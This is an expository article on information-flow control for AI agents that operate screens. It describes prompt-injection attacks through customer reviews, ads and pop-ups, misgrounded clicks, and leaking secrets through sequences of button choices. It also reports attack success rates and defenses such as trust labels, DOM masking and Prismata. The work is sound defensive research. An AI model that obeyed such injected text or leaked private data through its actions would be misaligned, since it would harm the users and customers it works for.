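# Information-flow control for AI agents that read screens and act on them

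## What does it mean to control information flow in an agent that reads a screen?

Information-flow control is a computer security method that limits where data can go after a program has read it. An ordinary access check decides whether a program may open a file, but doesn't control what the program does with the contents afterward. Information-flow control attaches a label to the data, carries the label through the computations that use it, and blocks an action when the labels on its inputs break a rule. Computer scientists developed most of the theory for military and shared computers in the 1970s and early 1980s, and later built it into programming languages and operating systems.

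A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software much as a person does, by looking at the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. The screen usually mixes the application's own buttons and menus with material from strangers, such as reviews, messages and advertisements. The agent often needs that material to do its job, so deleting it all would not work. The question is whether labels can limit what the agent carries from that material into its next click, keystroke or tool call (a structured request to another program).

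### One cycle of the agent

Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, divide the agent's work into repeating steps. At step t the application is in some state sₜ, and the agent receives an observation oₜ of that state. The observation is a screenshot, an accessibility tree (the structured list of buttons, fields and texts that software provides for screen readers), or both. From the user's instruction U, the history Hₜ of earlier steps and the observation, the agent chooses a semantic action aₜ. This is an operation with its target stated in words, plus any data that the operation needs. Grounding then locates the target on the screen and turns the semantic action into input commands ℓₜ:

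aₜ = Generate(U, Hₜ, oₜ)

ℓₜ = Ground(aₜ, oₜ)

The commands move the application to a new state, the agent receives a new observation and updates its history, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A single vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) may do both the choosing and the grounding in one call, so the division is conceptual. It is still useful because oₜ appears in both equations, which means that anything a stranger has put on the screen can do damage at either step.

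Choudhary and colleagues illustrate this with a task from WebArena, a benchmark of chores on realistic websites. Bob, who manages an online store, tells his agent to copy the customer review on the screen, word for word, into the product's Description field. The page holds the review, an advertisement, and an editing form with a Title field and a Description field. Bob trusts the form and its field names, which the application's developer wrote. Outsiders wrote the review and the advertisement.

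If all goes well, the agent chooses the semantic action Type("Description field", v), where v is the text of the review. Grounding turns this into a click at a point (x, y) inside the field, followed by keystrokes that enter v. The whole review ends up in Description, and the title doesn't change.

Suppose the review contains an instruction to put the text in the Title field. An agent that follows it chooses the wrong semantic action. Alternatively, the agent may correctly choose Description, but the advertisement causes the grounding step to return coordinates inside the Title field. The click is then wrong even though the semantic action is right, so a monitor that inspected only the agent's stated intention would miss the error. Choudhary and colleagues attacked an agent that was supposed to upvote a forum post. In four of five runs, it clicked the downvote button of a different post,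 although its program and semantic action remained correct.

A corrupted product title does little harm, but agents that approve refunds and answer customers run on the same cycle. Bob's administration pages also hold customers' addresses and wholesale prices, so besides taking wrong actions, an agent that has seen these pages could copy that information somewhere public.

### Prompt injection and the measured rates

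The problem with the review is prompt injection, in which an agent reads content as data but obeys it as an instruction. OpenAI, writing about its own browser agent, says these attacks target the agent inside the browser, whereas older attacks targeted the human user or flaws in the browser's code. Language models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data as a single stream of tokens, with nothing at the source to separate them, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains. Databases had a similar problem and largely solved it with prepared statements, which fix the command before any user's text arrives, but language models have no equivalent. Attackers can also use images. In *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) combined manipulated images with manipulated text and reported success rates at least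 26.4% higher than those of earlier attacks.

Developers train their models to resist injection, and the results have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks got past Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Screens were harder to defend than code. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. On a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, puts the single-attempt rate for computer use at 0.43% for the later Mythos Preview.

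The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. On a general Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September, that model matches or beats Opus 5 on every injection test covered. OpenAI's August results were weaker. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, but on 3.77% of indirect attacks like Bob's review, in which the instruction is hidden in a web page, an email or a file.

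These results support a serious objection to labeling. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison 2026). If the trend continues, the objection goes, models will soon resist injection so well that nobody will want the overhead and inconvenience of labels.

Zero successes in 129 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Even that bound assumes the trials were a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, which they were not, because real attackers choose their attacks and can try again. In the benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 99%, so some situations evidently resist repeated attempts. Repetition still greatly increases the risk, and an attacker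 can easily post another review.

A low rate of successful attacks in tests is also different in kind from a guarantee. A test averages over known attacks, while a guarantee has to cover every input, including attacks devised after studying the defense. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* draws on the history of image classifiers, where attackers repeatedly got around defenses built into the model, and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around a language model's separation of instructions from data. This extrapolates from past failures and could be wrong, but progress has not been steady. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust to injection than Opus 4.7 until it added safeguards outside the model. The misleading advertisement on Bob's page also need not contain any instruction, so a model's record of ignoring instructions may be a poor guide to where it will click.

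Labels can fail too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the labels, and the machinery that carries and enforces them, in the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for a system's guarantees to hold. If someone labels the advertisement as trusted, the guarantee fails for that page. The choice is therefore between a defense with a measured failure rate and one whose guarantee depends on correct labels and enforcement. The measured rate may well be good enough for a shop's product descriptions. It is much less reassuring for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages and can pay invoices, so the case for labels still holds there despite the recent numbers. Labels are also useful when there is no attacker, because a rule checked when the agent acts stops a forbidden payment whether it was caused by an injection or the model's own mistake.

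### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning supplied the standard mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Here, a lattice is a set of labels ordered from less to more restricted, in which any two labels have a least label that is at least as restricted as both. Real systems can have thousands of labels, but Bob's shop needs only the four given by two yes-or-no questions: could an outsider have affected this data (its integrity), and may an outsider see it (its confidentiality)?

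| Label | Example in Bob's shop | Where it may go |
|---|---|---|
| trusted, public | the field name "Description" | anywhere |
| untrusted, public | the customer review | anywhere that does not require trusted data |
| trusted, secret | the wholesale price that Bob typed in | anywhere that outsiders cannot see |
| untrusted, secret | a customer's private message giving a home address | only where outsiders cannot see it and nothing requires trusted data |

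Data may flow from one label to another only if the destination is at least as restricted. "Trusted, public" is at the bottom of the lattice and "untrusted, secret" is at the top. Data may not flow in either direction between the other two labels, "trusted, secret" and "untrusted, public".

When a computation combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is untrusted if either input is untrusted, and secret if either input is secret. A sentence that draws on both the review and the wholesale price is therefore untrusted and secret, which makes it more restricted than either source. Some papers order the labels the other way round and call the same operation a meet. The policy is a set of conditions at the sinks, the places where an action takes effect. Publishing to the shop's front page might require public data, and choosing which field to edit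 might require trusted data.

The integrity half of this scheme goes back to Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Earlier military models protected secrecy by keeping a program from passing what it had read to less privileged readers. Biba reversed this rule to protect integrity. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. He also described a "low-water mark" policy, under which a program may read anything, but its trust level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Neither policy suits Bob, because the strict one would stop his agent from reading the screenshot, and the low-water mark would let it read the screenshot but then bar it from editing the product form, which is the task he gave it.

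Data can reach a sink along two kinds of path. When the agent types the review into the form, the review's text arrives by copying, and this is an explicit flow. A translation or a paraphrase of the review would be an explicit flow too. An implicit flow is harder to see, because the data affects which action happens without appearing in it. Three lines of code are enough to produce one:

```
target = "Description"
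if "title" in review:
    target = "Title"
```

The author of the review decides which field the agent edits, even though no part of the review is copied into the variable `target`. Both possible values of `target` are constants that the programmer wrote, so a tracker that followed only copies would always mark it as trusted.

The usual remedy is a program-counter label, which takes its name from the register that records a processor's place in a program. J. S. Fenton described a machine with a label of this sort in 1974. The program-counter label, pc for short, is the join of the labels on all the conditions that led execution to the current line. Every assignment adds it in:

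label(variable) = label(expression) ⊔ pc

On the first line pc is trusted, so `target` is trusted. The condition on the second line depends on the review, so pc is untrusted inside the branch. The constant on the third line is trusted, but joining its label with pc's makes `target` untrusted. A sink that requires a trusted field name will now reject it. After the branch ends, pc returns to its earlier value.

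### Following data and comparing runs

The scheme so far is taint tracking, a mechanism that follows one run of a program at a time. Taint is the mark that data came from a restricted source or was affected by one, and the tracker carries the mark along as the program runs. It can miss the influence of a restricted source when that influence comes from a line not executing, as the same three lines show. Suppose the review does not contain the word "title". The third line never executes, so `target` keeps the trusted label from the first line and the sink accepts it. But the value still depended on the review, because `target` would have been "Title" if the review had contained that word.

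To see that influence one has to set two runs next to each other. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave this idea its classic form in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), under the name noninterference. They imagined groups of users sharing a computer. One group does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands from the history would leave everything the other group sees unchanged. In an agent, the things that must not interfere are inputs. Let t stand for the trusted inputs to a run and u for all the untrusted ones, including anything an outsider puts on the screen in response to the agent's earlier steps. Let Act(t, u) be the resulting sequence of actions at the sinks that require trusted data. Noninterference for integrity then says:

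for all t, u and u′: Act(t, u) = Act(t, u′)

For confidentiality, let p be the public inputs, s the secret ones, and Pub(p, s) everything that outsiders can observe:

for all p, s and s′: Pub(p, s) = Pub(p, s′)

The two statements have the same form: strangers cannot change what the agent does (integrity), and secrets cannot change what strangers see (confidentiality). Language models usually sample their outputs at random, so for real agents the equality has to hold between probability distributions or between runs with the same random seed.

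No single run can show that either condition holds, because each is a claim about pairs of runs. A tracker can give good evidence that a condition holds, and a tracker of the right design can enforce it, but a tracker can also be wrong in two ways. It can miss an influence, as with the untaken branch, or it can mark data as untrusted when there was no influence. For example, if a program multiplies the length of the review by zero, the result is zero whatever the review contains, so there is no interference, but the tracker still marks the result untrusted. This second kind of error is called overtainting, and it makes a system block harmless actions.

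Compilers can close the gap left by untaken branches because they can read the program's text before it runs. They examine both sides of the `if` and mark `target` as untrusted whichever side is taken. A language model that reads Bob's page and picks a field has no written branches to inspect, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the model mixes all its inputs. The cautious course is to treat everything the model produces after seeing the review as untrusted, which is Biba's low-water mark again, with the same inconvenience.

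### Why the strict version forbids Bob's task

If the product form accepts only trusted data, Bob's agent cannot do its task without violating the integrity condition. In one run the review reads "The handle broke after a week", and in another it reads "Lovely glaze". Bob's instruction and the form are the same in both runs, so t is the same, and noninterference requires identical actions, including identical typed text. But an agent that does what Bob asked copies the review into Description, so its typed text differs between the runs. An agent that satisfied the condition would type the same thing no matter what the customer wrote. Better tracking would not help, because the task requires untrusted data to affect the form.

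Even a step that doesn't use the review can fail the test if the policy applies to raw input commands. A long review may push the form down the page, so the agent has to click lower to reach the same Save button. The click coordinates then depend on the review, although nothing has gone wrong. Choudhary and colleagues avoid this by applying their grounding requirement to the object that the command acts on, so that untrusted content must not change which field or button receives the click.

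The obvious fix is to split the typing action into its operation, target and text. The operation and target must be the same for every possible review, while the text may vary. Under this weaker condition, Bob's task is allowed. Both attacks on the Title field remain violations because the sentence in the review would change the target in the semantic action, and the advertisement would change the object that the click hits.

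This repair works only in some cases. Suppose Bob next asks the agent to hide the review if it contains abuse and to leave it alone otherwise. The review now has to influence which operation the agent performs, so no fixed operation will work. The system must let one yes-or-no answer about untrusted text affect a decision that normally requires trusted data. Deliberately allowing this is called endorsement, and Choudhary and colleagues require the agent to fix the terms of an endorsement before it has access to the untrusted text. Confidentiality needs its own exceptions, called declassifications. For example, an agent that tells a customer when her parcel will arrive releases information from Bob's private order records. Every usable system for controlling information flow in agents therefore enforces noninterference with exceptions, and its security depends on who chooses the exceptions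 and how much information each one lets through.

An exception also affects the next cycle. After the agent types the stranger's review into the form, the next screenshot shows it in the Description field, which belongs to the trusted application. If the system assigned labels by position alone, it would now label the review as trusted, and the model that chooses the next action would receive any instruction in it as trusted text. Choudhary and colleagues' system therefore has to track which text it inserted and hide that text from this model.

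## How can parts of a screen be given trust labels?

A system must attach trust labels to data before it can track them, and this is hard to do with a screen. When an agent calls a tool that fetches customer reviews, the system knows where the whole result came from and can mark it untrusted. A screenshot of Bob's page combines the Save button, the review and the advertisement in a single image, with no record of who supplied each part.

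The agent's actions don't help much with assigning trust labels either. A tool call to send an email has a fixed meaning, but "click element 101" might place an order, answer a stranger or reset a password, depending on the page. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) calls this the web entanglement problem. To work out what a click would do, a defense has to read the page, which contains the attacker's text.

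### Where a label can come from

The crudest choice is to give the whole frame the label of its least trusted content. This is safe and requires no knowledge of the layout. But like Biba's low-water mark, it would stop Bob's agent from editing the form, because a single advertisement would make even the field names untrusted. Villa and Tan found 90,408 pieces of untrusted content in a sample of 5,664 web pages, about 16 per page, so most frames would probably be labeled untrusted.

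A browser allows finer labels, on individual elements of a page. It builds each page from a Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of nested elements such as headings, forms and buttons. Each element has a tag giving its type and often has class names that the site's developer chose. The browser also computes which rectangle of the screen each element occupies, so an element's label can be applied to the pixels in that rectangle.

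The DOM doesn't record who wrote each part of a page, however. Advertisements often arrive in an iframe, a page embedded from another web address, so the browser can at least identify that address. But the review and the Save button both come from the shop's own server. The review's template distinguishes it from the button. Developers usually write one template for all reviews, so every review has the same tags and class names.

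People can write rules that use this regularity. Choudhary and colleagues pair a trust label with a CSS selector, a pattern that matches elements by tag, class or other attributes, so a single rule covers every comment on a forum. Their rule files have 18 entries for WebArena's forum, 24 for its shop, 66 for the code-hosting site GitLab and 123 for a shop administration site like Bob's. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 30 selectors per site were enough for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. The teams may have counted differently, but Choudhary and colleagues used more than twice as many for GitLab, which suggests that it isn't obvious when such a list is complete.

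They also disagree about what to distrust. Nikolić and colleagues treat official product descriptions as trusted because the site's owner can vouch for them. Choudhary and colleagues trust the developer of the shop software and mark product names and descriptions as untrusted, even on the administration site. The stricter choice looks better for Bob, because his agent has just pasted a stranger's review into a product description.

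The accessibility tree is a weaker source of labels because it gives each element's role, name, value, position and size, but not its author. Prismata takes its labels from the DOM and uses the accessibility tree only to pass the filtered page to the agent.

Finally, site owners could mark the untrusted regions, since they know which templates display other people's text. In their main experiments, Nikolić and colleagues assume that owners have added an "untrusted" attribute to the relevant elements. If owners haven't done this, software has to supply the labels.

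### Labeling a page with its text removed

Nikolić and colleagues use a language model to find the untrusted parts of a page, but they remove the text first so that an attacker's words can't cause the model to treat them as trusted. Their program replaces each piece of text with a note of its length, replaces image names and user-written parts of links with placeholders, and deletes scripts. It keeps the tags, class names and nesting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives this skeleton and writes selectors for the regions where untrusted content would appear. In later rounds, the program prompts the model for any regions it missed, and then applies the selectors to the real page.

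The model also receives a short description of the site, for example that property owners and guests write Booking's listings and reviews. Nikolić and colleagues describe the boundaries as inferred from DOM structure alone, which slightly overstates the role of structure, because the structure of a hotel listing doesn't reveal whether Booking or the hotel wrote it.

They compared the selectors with labels made by hand, counting types of element (those with the same tag and class) instead of individual elements, and averaged three runs:

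| Site | Model and people agree | Only the model marked it | Model missed it | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 0.879 |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.997 |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 0.840 |

F1 combines precision (the share of the model's marks that were right) with recall (the share of untrusted types that it found), and a perfect score is 1. The percentages in each row are shares of all the types that either the model or the people marked, so they understate the model's miss rate. The model missed 8.5/(72.4 + 8.5), or about 10.5%, of the types that people marked as untrusted on GitLab, and about 6.9% on Booking.

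A miss is much more serious than an extra mark. An extra mark hides something harmless, such as a button's caption, and the agent may fail its task. A miss lets a stranger's text reach the planner, the model that decides on actions. An attacker who studies the site can look for the missed field and write there, so a miss rate of 8.5% doesn't mean that 91.5% of attacks will be blocked. The only protection left is then the planner's own resistance to injection.

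Nikolić and colleagues measured how much that resistance helped. They strengthened the attacks in WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection against web agents, and ran them on GitLab against Claude Sonnet 4. With correct labels, no attack succeeded. When they wrongly labeled one element as trusted, the issue description containing the attacks, 6% succeeded (±5 points). The rate was 17% (±8) with no defense and 8% (±8) with only a warning in the prompt. The margins are too wide to show whether the mislabeled defense did better than the warning. They conclude that one bad label reduced the defense to roughly the level of a prompt warning, which seems right.

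### Prismata: trust that can only fall

Villa and Tan accept that a labeling model will sometimes see an attacker's text and try to limit what the text can do. Their design uses the critical path, the chain of elements from the root of the DOM to a given element. On Bob's page, the path to the Save button might run from the page through the main area and the product form to the button. The reviews are on a different branch.

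Prismata filters each page before the agent sees it:

1. A policy model reads the user's task, and nothing from the page, and decides which sources of content the task needs. The possible sources are the site's developer, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external parties such as advertisers.
2. An "action gate" considers each button, link and field separately. A language model receives the task and the element's critical path, and decides whether the task calls for using that element. A review that isn't on the path to Save can't affect the decision about Save.
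3. "Biba parsing", named after Kenneth Biba's integrity model, labels the page from the top down. The labeling model sees an element and its ancestors, but not its children or siblings. It chooses a label, and the system locks that label before revealing the next level. If the model meets a sign that outsiders' content is about to begin, such as a "Customer Reviews" heading, everything below gets the untrusted label and the model reads no further down that branch.
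4. Ordinary code applies the results. It removes outsiders' content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest of their content read-only. It also rejects any action on an element that the agent may not use.

The third step is a join, carried out at every level of the tree:

label(child) = judgment(child) ⊔ label(parent)

Text deep inside a review can't make itself trusted again, whatever it contains. An element's final permission is the stricter of the two results:

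permission(e) = min(gate(e), Biba(e))

If the labeler wrongly marks an element near the root as untrusted, the agent can't use anything below it. Even correctly marking a review as untrusted can disable the Reply button that the developer placed inside it.

The attacker's text can be in three positions relative to the element the attacker wants the agent to use. If the text is off the critical path, it never reaches the action gate. If it is on the path but below a warning sign, Biba parsing stops before reaching it. The text is dangerous when it is on the path with no warning sign above it, because both models may read it before they decide.

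Villa and Tan surveyed real pages to find out how common this is. They give the survey's size as more than 1,500 heavily visited sites in their introduction and as 2,832 domains in their methods, where they also describe an equal number of pages from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing tasks. Of the 90,408 paths to untrusted content, 1,086 (1.2%) had something below the content that an agent could click or fill in. Of these, 94 (0.10% of all paths) had no warning sign above. Ordinary links accounted for 79 of the 94, and these are harmless if the site follows the convention that opening a link changes nothing. The other 15 make up 0.017% of all paths.

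These percentages are small partly because the denominator includes every piece of untrusted text, most of which had no control below it. Among the paths that did lead to a control, 8.7% had no warning sign. Across the 5,664 pages, 94 cases is about one per 60 pages, and 15 cases is about one per 380. An agent that visits hundreds of pages a day would encounter a few such cases. Language models annotated both who owned each element and where the warning signs were, so the counts depend on the same kind of judgment that Prismata relies on.

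Villa and Tan then attacked a GPT-5.4-mini agent on WebArena with three kinds of deceptive pop-up. Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% and raised task completion under attack from 4.5% to 23.0%. Without attacks, Prismata lowered completion from 29.9% to 26.6%, a relative drop of about one ninth. With caching, the simulated model cost of a 20-task run rose from $1.11 to $1.62. Adaptive versions of the pop-ups succeeded in 65% to 100% of 20 tasks without Prismata and in none with it, though zero in 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

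The attack results are strong but narrow, because all three attacks were pop-ups and an attack succeeded if the agent interacted with one. The WASP tests add little, since only one of 21 attempts succeeded against the undefended agent. A separate check compared six models' labels with an expert's on 20 pages, each of which took about an hour to annotate. The expert would also have allowed 98.7% of the elements that the most precise model, GPT-5.4-nano, let through. That model withheld about 17% of the elements that the expert would have allowed. As Villa and Tan point out, an average like this can hide one bad label on a critical button.

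Choudhary and colleagues object that a review the agent may read but not click can still steer it toward any button the task permits. Prismata also handles only text, so it does not protect against instructions inside a picture.

### The honest site owner

Each of these methods depends on trusting the site's developer, who writes the class names, the headings and any explicit marks. Nikolić and colleagues explicitly assume that the site's owner is honest, meaning that the owner doesn't put attacks in the regions they control. An "active" honest owner also labels the untrusted regions, while a "passive" one doesn't. They argue that a malicious site is unsafe to visit in any case, and that half of internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organizations with reputations to protect. An agent could keep a list of such domains and use weaker defenses elsewhere.

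A list of reputable domains is a reasonable defense against criminals, but a weaker one against ordinary businesses. W3C (2025), the consortium that develops web standards, published minutes of a November 2025 meeting at which one participant described a publisher that doesn't want machines to crawl its site. Such a publisher would want to mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted, so the participant concluded that "incentives don't align." The list wouldn't help, because the publisher might well be on it.

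A system could solve half of this problem by joining the owner's label with its own, so that the owner could lower trust but never raise it. The advertisements would then stay untrusted however the publisher marked them. The publisher could still hide its articles from the agent, which is inconvenient but much less dangerous.

Even an honest site owner can forget to mark an element. In the scheme of Nikolić and colleagues, an unmarked element counts as trusted, so a developer who adds a comment box and forgets the attribute leaves users' comments trusted. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting models to tools, chose the opposite default for its own hints, called annotations. Software should assume that a tool without annotations may be destructive and may deal with the outside world. Many tools still ship without annotations, and programs vary in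 how strictly they apply the default. The same default would be more restrictive for screens, because on a site with no marks it would label the whole frame untrusted.

Site owners can already label tools in the browser. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites that offer tools to agents to set an "untrustedContentHint" on any tool that returns users' posts or other outside data. The hint covers the tool's output, not a region of the screen. In separate advice to agent builders, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends telling the model about the hint and keeping the marked output apart from instructions, though these steps don't by themselves block an action. The same advice warns that a dishonest site owner may hide instructions in the site's own tool descriptions.

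### Desktop programs, phones and pictures

Outside the browser there is usually no DOM, and the nearest substitute is the accessibility tree, which is often missing or wrong. In *Screen2AX*, Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues (2025) inspected macOS programs. Of 99 popular ones, 36% had complete trees and 18% had no useful tree. In a random sample of 452, the figures were 29% and 33%. They also found trees that listed invisible elements or put elements in the wrong place, and a label attached to a misplaced rectangle would cover the wrong pixels. According to *ScaleCUA* (2025), some controls in macOS's own System Settings have no corresponding tree, and a wrong click there could do real damage. *Tactile* (2026) reports that trees can also contain stale information and differ between operating systems. Phones have accessibility trees too, but *PriMobiBench* (2026) reports that most phone agents work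 mainly from screenshots.

Software can rebuild a missing accessibility tree from the screen's pixels. Muryn and colleagues do this with an F1 score of 77%. The rebuilt tree helps an agent find buttons, but it doesn't help much with trust, because an attacker may have drawn part of the image it is built from. If a stranger uploads a picture of a button, the rebuilt tree may well list it as a real button.

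Even a browser can't distinguish the parts of every region. A canvas, which some maps and document editors use, is a single DOM element on which a program can draw anything. A video or a photograph is also a single element. The system can give each of these only one label. That works for a stranger's photograph, because any text in it is as untrusted as the rest. A document editor that draws both its menus and other people's comments on one canvas is harder to label, because the system must mark either the menus as untrusted or the comments as trusted. The same problem arises when a whole frame gets one label, and when a window shows a remote computer.

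Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI*, judge the pixels by their content instead. They extract the text from an image, check the image's metadata and look for anomalies in each patch, then compute a trust score for every patch and blur those that score low. They report detecting 94% of injections across text and images, against 52% for keyword filtering. But such a score estimates whether content looks like an attack, not whether an outsider could have affected it, so the misleading advertisement on Bob's page could well pass. These scores may be useful where the origin is unknown, but they can't support a guarantee.

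### Labels for private pixels

The same pixels also need confidentiality labels. With many agents, the device sends every screenshot to the company that runs the model, so that company is the first outsider to see the screen. The DOM's clues about who wrote the content aren't enough to determine what is private, because Bob's wholesale price and a product's name may appear in identical table cells.

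In *GUIGuard-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find private regions on their own, using 4,080 screenshots from 241 agent runs. People drew a box around each private region and recorded its category, its risk level and whether the task needed it. On average, the eight models correctly judged whether a screenshot contained anything private 89.0% of the time on Android and 63.3% on PCs. They found the right text in roughly the right place for 52.9% of private elements on Android and 13.5% on PCs. They both found the element and got every label right for only 8.8% on Android and 0.6% on PCs. A system that relied on these models to cover private regions on a PC would have left most of them visible.

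Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CAPED* that fixed labels are unsuitable here because the same photograph may be necessary for one task and irrelevant to another. Their software runs on the trusted side, before a screenshot is sent to the remote model. It first turns the user's request into a list of needs, each naming an app, a subject and a type of subject. At each step, it identifies the kind of screen, divides the screen into text, icons and images, and covers protected elements that don't match a need. If the user asks to send a beach photo to Bob, the software should reveal that photo and cover the family pictures next to it. In information-flow terms, the photo can keep its secret label, and the task authorizes declassifying it to one particular reader.

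Shen and colleagues planted private facts in 28 tasks and scored how much of them someone could infer from the screenshots of successful runs. The score fell from 0.766 with no protection to 0.268 with it. Anonymizing only the text lowered the score only to 0.752, because faces, photographs and other visual clues remained. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the agent completed 64 of 116 tasks with the protection and 77 without it. They consider a model provider that follows the rules but may keep or study what it receives, but they don't consider prompt injection. Their prototype also treats any screen that its rules don't cover as public, so screenshots of an unclassified medical app would go to the provider unmasked.

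## What happens to labels inside a language model?

Suppose every element on Bob's page has the correct label. The agent's model reads the whole page, along with Bob's instruction and the record of earlier steps, and produces a short output, such as a click on one button. The system needs a label for that output before it can check the click against a policy. In an ordinary program, the system could work out the label from the code, but a language model has no code that shows which inputs a particular output depends on.

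### Why the output takes every input's label

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, converts the text in its context into a sequence of tokens. If the model accepts images, it also cuts each screenshot into small patches and adds them to the sequence. At every layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Each head gives every position it covers a weight above zero, and the weights add up to 1. Some models limit certain layers to nearby positions, but information can still travel further over several layers. Any output token may therefore depend on any word or image patch before it.

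This leaves one safe default. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the items in the context, let ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ be their labels, and let y be the output. Suppose the system gave y a label that was not at least as restrictive as some ℓᵢ. That would be correct only if no change to xᵢ could ever change y, and nobody can show this for a large language model and every possible text. The label of y must therefore be at least as restrictive as every ℓᵢ. The least restrictive label that meets this condition is the join:

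label(y) = pc ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

The formula includes the program-counter label, pc, because the surrounding program may call the model only under some condition. If the program calls the model to write an apology only when a review is angry, whether an apology exists depends on the review, even if the model never receives it.

*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, applies this formula to its quarantined model, which reads untrusted content and returns answers but cannot act. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced the FIDES defense, likewise joins the labels of all messages and tool descriptions the model receives. The paper calls this rule sound but possibly too conservative.

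The rule is especially restrictive for an agent that works in a loop, because each output becomes part of the context for the next step. One stranger's review makes every later output untrusted, as under Biba's low-water mark, and one private message makes every later output secret. The review does not make earlier tokens untrusted, since tokens the model produced before the review arrived cannot depend on it. Apart from that, separating the influence of different sources inside a model remains an open research challenge, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

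### A click that leaves no trace

Bob now asks his agent to read a customer's private message, press Refund if the goods arrived broken, and press Close otherwise. The agent behaves as if it were running this code:

```
if message reports damage:
    click("Refund")
else:
    click("Close")
```

The customer writes "The bowl arrived cracked", and the agent presses Refund. If she had written "The bowl arrived late", the agent would have pressed Close. One word determined which button the agent pressed, but click("Refund") contains nothing from her message, because the developer wrote both button names. A tracker that looked for copied, translated or paraphrased text would find none and label the click trusted and public.

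The join rule labels the click untrusted and secret, like the message. Both labels are correct, because an outsider determined which button the agent pressed, and anyone who sees that the customer got a refund learns something about what she wrote. But the label doesn't show whether the influence was proper. If the message had contained an instruction to press Refund and the agent had obeyed it, the click and its label would have been the same. A policy that blocks that click would also block the legitimate one, so Bob's task needs an endorsement.

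A choice between two buttons carries at most one bit of information, but an agent makes many choices. A click on one of 16 buttons can carry four bits, so 14 such clicks could convey a 16-digit card number without the agent typing a digit. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small formal language for agent programs, considers a weaker rule that ignores this kind of influence. It warns that the rule protects least where data and control are interchangeable, because control can then leak data efficiently. Language models fit that description well because they routinely turn text into decisions.

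### Narrowing the label by running the model again

The join rule often marks an output as untrusted because of an input that the model didn't need. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how many people live in New York City. A web search returns a trusted page and an untrusted page that both contain the answer. The join rule labels the reply untrusted, although the trusted page would have been enough.

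Their method tries to find a smaller set of inputs that would have produced much the same answer:

1. The system runs the model on everything and obtains an answer y.
2. For each less restrictive label L′, it keeps only the documents that L′ allows and measures how well the model still predicts y. The label is a candidate if U(y | all documents) − U(y | documents allowed by L′) ≤ λ. Here U is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and λ is the loss that the designer will tolerate.
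3. The system picks a candidate and runs the model again on the allowed documents alone.
4. It discards y and returns the new answer, y′, with the label L′.

The last two steps provide the guarantee. An attacker may cause the second step to classify an important document as irrelevant, in which case the model writes y′ without that document. The answer may be worse, but its text cannot contain anything from the excluded source. Siddiqui and colleagues compare this to secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once for each security level and gives each run only the data allowed at that level.

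They tested the method on Llama 2 models, which date from 2023. The label could be improved in 20 of 40 short conversations with tool calls. The method improved it in 17 of these with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Asking the model which documents had influenced it improved the label in 9 and 16, respectively. A harder test used pairs of articles from a fake-news dataset. The join rule was too strict for only 647 of 3,465 questions (19%), and the method corrected 57% of those with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. The models are old and the agent test is small, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a current agent would benefit.

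*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates influence before the model produces its final answer. It divides the agent's history into labeled regions, and a "screener" selects the regions that matter for the next step. The system joins the labels of the selected regions and masks any region that the joined label does not cover. The agent's model then uses the remaining history to choose its next tool call. If the joined label violates the policy for that tool, the system asks the user to confirm the call.

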